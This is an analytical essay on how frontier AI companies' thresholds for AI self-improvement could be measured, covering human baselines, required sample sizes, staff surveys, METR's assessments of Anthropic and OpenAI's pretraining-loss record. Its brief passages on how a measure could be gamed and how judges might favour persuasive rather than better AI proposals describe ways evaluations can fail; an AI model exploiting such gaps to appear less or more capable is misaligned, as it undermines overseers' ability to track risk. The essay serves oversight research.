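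The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) said in May is still the foundation of its approach, defines two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. The Critical level requires either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

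The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. One is reached when AI has substantially sped up AI development compared with historical rates, and the other when AI can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

| Company | Threshold | Type of definition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Substitute for all research scientists and engineers | Replacement |
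| Anthropic | Double the rate of progress | Speedup |
| OpenAI, High | A mid-career engineer's help for every researcher | Comparison with a typical human |
| OpenAI, Critical | Superhuman research-scientist agent | Better than the best human |
| OpenAI, Critical | A generation in a fifth of the time | Speedup |
| Google DeepMind | Progress well above historical rates | Speedup |
| Google DeepMind | Automate any AI research team's work | Replacement |

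None of these thresholds is defined as a multiple of the gap between median and top human researchers. OpenAI's superhuman research scientist is the closest to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), but it is also the vaguest. The forum essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI needs to supply a criterion if the term means something beyond today's narrow superhuman performance. It also notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card lists outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement.

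The speedup thresholds are clearer, but they require a choice of units. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Anthropic measures progress on a logarithmic scale, so doubling that rate means an 81-fold increase in a year rather than an 18-fold one.

This makes the threshold harder to meet through research alone than it may seem. If computing power still grows threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, three times their earlier rate on a logarithmic scale. But a 27-fold increase in computing power would produce the same total without faster research, so Anthropic needs the condition about automation.

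### Finding a top researcher to compare with

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the test an AI takes, and those people are usually whoever is available. If one researcher in 1,000 is a top researcher, a baseline of 24 randomly chosen researchers has only a 2.4% chance of including one, and an evaluator would need about 2,300 for a 90% chance. Inviting famous researchers is quicker but expensive. Someone who earns $30 million for 2,000 hours a year costs $600,000 for a 40-hour test, and their employer may value that week at much more.

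The best score in a human baseline is also a poor measure of the top researcher's ability, because it partly reflects luck. Evaluators can reduce this problem by using one set of tasks to identify the strongest people and another to measure them. They also have to give people the same tools, time and number of attempts as the AI, or decide explicitly which of any advantages the AI has in these count as part of its ability.

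Even with the right people, a test can be too easy. If the top researcher scores 95% and the AI 99%, the AI may be slightly better or far better. The forum thread *wunan's Shortform* quotes a complaint that all of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability were close to saturation, meaning its models had almost reached the maximum score. Tests without a fixed maximum, such as making a program run as fast as possible, stay useful for longer, but eventually the program can't be made any faster.

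Open-ended work has no maximum score, but judges have to assess it. Suppose one AI's proposals are truly better than a top researcher's 70% of the time and another's are better 90% of the time. If the judges pick the better proposal with 60% accuracy, as Claude Fable 5 did on the TASTE benchmark, they will prefer the first AI's proposals 54% of the time and the second's 58%. Telling the two AIs apart reliably would take about 2,400 comparisons for each.

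More comparisons help only if the judges' mistakes are random. If judges consistently reject ideas they don't understand, an AI's score could fall as the AI improves. Evaluators can let judges ask questions or watch AIs argue for opposite conclusions, but they still need some problems with known answers to check whether the judges are choosing better ideas or just more persuasive ones.

### How many projects it takes

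Project value probably has a heavy tail, which is a problem if we ignore opinions and wait to see how valuable each project turns out to be. If the natural logarithm of value has an SD of 2, about one project in six is worth over 7 times as much as the median project, and about one in 44 is worth over 55 times as much. The best tenth of projects then account for about three quarters of the total value.

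To compare an AI with a researcher, we can average the logarithms of their projects' values. The number of projects needed on each side is

*n* = 2*σ*²(1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln *r*)²,

where *σ* is the SD of log value and *r* is how many times as valuable the AI's typical project is. The 1.96 keeps the chance of finding a difference where none exists at 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

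| AI's advantage | Projects per side, SD of 2 | Projects per side, SD of 0.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 times | 37 | 9 |
| 2 times | 131 | 31 |
| 1.25 times | 1,260 | 290 |

The last column uses the spread that luck causes in the citations of physicists' papers. Nobody has published the corresponding figure for projects at AI companies, so an SD of 2 is only an assumption. If each project takes a person three months, 37 projects take more than nine years and 1,260 take 315 years. An AI could finish its share much sooner, but the top researcher is one person and would need all of that time.

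Giving both sides the same problems would reduce the number of projects needed, from 37 to 19 if half the variance in log value comes from the problem rather than the solution. But the comparison would then leave out the ability to choose a problem, which is a large part of research taste.

Detecting a SIAR takes far more data, because we also have to measure the gap between the top and median researchers. If *a*, *t* and *m* are the average log values for the AI, the top researcher and the median one, an AI exactly at the SIAR mark has

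*a* − 3*t* + 2*m* = 0.

An error in *t* counts three times and an error in *m* twice, so the variance of the result is 1 + 9 + 4 = 14 times that of a single average. For a simple comparison of two averages, the variance is twice that of a single average. If each gap is a factor of 3.7, distinguishing a SIAR from an AI that is only one gap ahead of the top researcher therefore takes seven times as many projects as a simple comparison, or about 257 each from the AI, the top researcher and the median one. At three months per project, the top researcher would need 64 years.

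These numbers are optimistic in two ways. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so we have to choose a value for projects that produce nothing. Averaging logarithms also compares typical projects, so an AI that usually fails but occasionally finds something enormously valuable would score poorly, and we might need hundreds of projects to see even one of its successes.

### Tests that don't need an expert's opinion

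A company could get more data by asking its AIs and researchers to predict the results of experiments before anyone runs them. It could score the predictions with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the result occurs, 0 if it doesn't). Someone who gives a result an 80% chance gets a penalty of 0.04 if it occurs and 0.64 if it doesn't. Telling 70% accuracy from 60% takes about 350 experiments for each group, or fewer if the AIs and researchers predict the same ones. A large company could collect that many fairly quickly.

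Good predictions help in choosing experiments, but this test doesn't measure the ability to invent them or to know which results matter. A researcher who perfectly predicts the results of 350 minor adjustments may never think of the experiment that changes the field. The company also runs only experiments that someone thought worthwhile, so the test doesn't show how well an AI would judge ideas that the company's staff rejected.

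Computer-checked proofs almost entirely avoid the problem of weak judges, because a simple program can verify an argument that no person could have found. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the theorem they had in mind. The test doesn't measure the ability to choose which theorems are worth proving, and it doesn't apply to most AI research, where there is nothing to prove.

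A third option is to let an AI develop a training method and then measure the gain on problems it has never seen. This is closer to what AI companies need, and it catches methods that only exploit quirks of the practice problems. But testing many methods on the same hidden problems makes the best result misleading. If the measurement has a random error of one point, the best of 150 useless methods will typically appear to gain 2.6 points. Evaluators therefore need a second hidden set that they use only once, on the final method. Evaluators also choose the goal and how to score it, so an AI could score very well without having to decide what to work on.

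To also test the choice of research directions, a company could give AIs and top researchers equal computing budgets, let each pick their own directions, and assign the same kind of agents to carry out the work. This would test taste almost directly, but the sample would be small because each direction counts as only one project.

### Asking researchers how much AI helps

Companies can more easily ask their staff how much AI has sped up their work. But in a survey of 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, METR found that the answers depend heavily on what is asked. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, while median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording.

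METR warns that gains in speed usually overstate gains in value, because people start doing tasks that AI has made much faster. Suppose a researcher used to spend 40 hours a week on an analysis, and AI cuts that to 32. The researcher uses the other eight hours to build data dashboards with AI that would have taken 80 hours without it. The week's work would have taken 120 hours without AI, so the researcher is working three times as fast. But if the dashboards are worth only as much as four hours of the old analysis, the value of the week's work has risen by just 10%.

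Even the value figures may be too high. In METR's early-2025 experiment, people overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who knew about this result, gave the lowest estimates of value in the survey. Seven respondents answered tenfold or more on at least two value questions. METR could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

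The sample was not random either. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and more than a third of the participants were academics or PhD students. The survey is better evidence of what users of AI tools believe than of how much those tools speed up progress at AI companies. METR suggests asking managers or people who study productivity, who may give less biased answers about a whole company.

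Companies' own surveys have provided weaker evidence. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed.

Counting code has a similar problem. Kwa tried to infer researchers' gains from the growth of Anthropic's code output, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions. A commenter on his post noted that if half the work is something other than coding and is a strict bottleneck, even infinitely fast coding could at most double useful code output. If a company's code output rises much more than that, researchers may have found ways around the bottleneck, or they may be writing code they would not have bothered with before.

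### Measuring the pace of a whole company

The speedup thresholds require an estimate for a whole company rather than one worker. METR got unusual access to Anthropic's data in 2026 to make one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. If "most" means 60%, AI's contribution alone would raise the pace to 1.6 times the earlier one.

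An interval this wide can't show whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold of exactly 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed it. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in Anthropic's private report, but that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

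Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

One rival explanation uses only public data. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason. AI agents were too weak at the time to explain this. Anthropic's pace doubled only in late 2025, so it may have been getting the same one-time gain later. This explanation is a serious one because each company appears to have sped up once rather than twice. But METR also saw internal data on training and computing power, which may have given it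 reasons it could not publish for rejecting this explanation.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss as a simpler measure of progress and published OpenAI's own record on it. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Unlike most tests, this measure needs no human baseline or judge.

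In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results of 13 OpenAI models on code from the company's own codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the yearly fall in perplexity rose from 2% to 14%.

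This doesn't show that research became seven times as fast, let alone that AIs caused the speedup. The forum user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that fixing the problem let it apply two years of human research at once and use computing power that had been available for some time.

The ratio can show a large acceleration when research has not sped up at all. Suppose researchers improve training methods at a constant rate, but their company trains no large model for 24 months. Over the next nine months, it puts all their improvements to use, including those found during that time. The company gets 33 months of improvement in nine months, 3.7 times the true rate of research. Compared with the previous 24 months, which showed no improvement, the acceleration looks infinite.

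Part of the gain may well come from better methods rather than more chips. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who wrote that efficiency gains appear to be a very large part of the acceleration of AI research. But efficiency gains can come from human researchers, from AIs or from people using AIs, and a model's loss does not show which. To distinguish these sources, OpenAI would have to publish the computing power used for each model, the dates when it found the main improvements, and who or what proposed and tested them.

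Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The Epoch Capabilities Index has recently grown by 15 points a year, so that difference is about a year and a half of progress.

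The opposite also happens. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a break in the trend of OpenAI's loss that does not appear in capability indexes. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use long outputs, which loss does not measure.

Equal steps in loss also don't have equal meaning. Some text is impossible to predict, so loss can't fall to zero, and nobody knows the minimum. If a model's loss falls from 0.50 to 0.40, it has eliminated half of its avoidable error if the minimum is 0.30, but only a quarter if the minimum is 0.10. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this unknown minimum among the difficulties that OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged. It adds that companies could game the measure, since a model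 could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z.

### One AI, several dates

Anthropic's threshold has already shown that two of the definitions can give different results. In a stock-market filing on November 10, 2026, which Zinner quotes, Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. But in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, and the model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's research staff.

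We should expect this from AIs with a jagged profile, which are far above people at some tasks and below them at others. Suppose an AI codes well enough to double a company's rate of progress but has only half the median researcher's taste. Suppose also that a top researcher has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, and that AI taste keeps growing by a constant factor each year. The time the AI needs to meet the other definitions then depends on how quickly AI taste grows from the median researcher's level to the top researcher's.

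| Definition | If crossing takes one year | If crossing takes three years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles the rate of progress | Now | Now |
| Has the median researcher's taste | 6 months | 1.6 years |
| Has the top researcher's taste | 1.5 years | 4.6 years |
| SIAR, judged by taste | 3.5 years | 10.6 years |

Faster progress would shorten all these times, but the same AI line would still meet the definitions on different dates. Becoming the best at every task could take even longer than matching the top researcher's taste, because it depends on whichever skill takes longest to reach that level.

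Replacement could also come surprisingly late. At a company that once had 1,000 researchers, AIs might do everything except choose the main research directions, which one exceptional person still does better. The company might be making progress five times as fast as in 2024, enough for OpenAI's Critical level if the pace lasts several months. But as long as that person's departure would slow the project, AIs cannot fully substitute for the company's researchers, even if the other 999 have already left.
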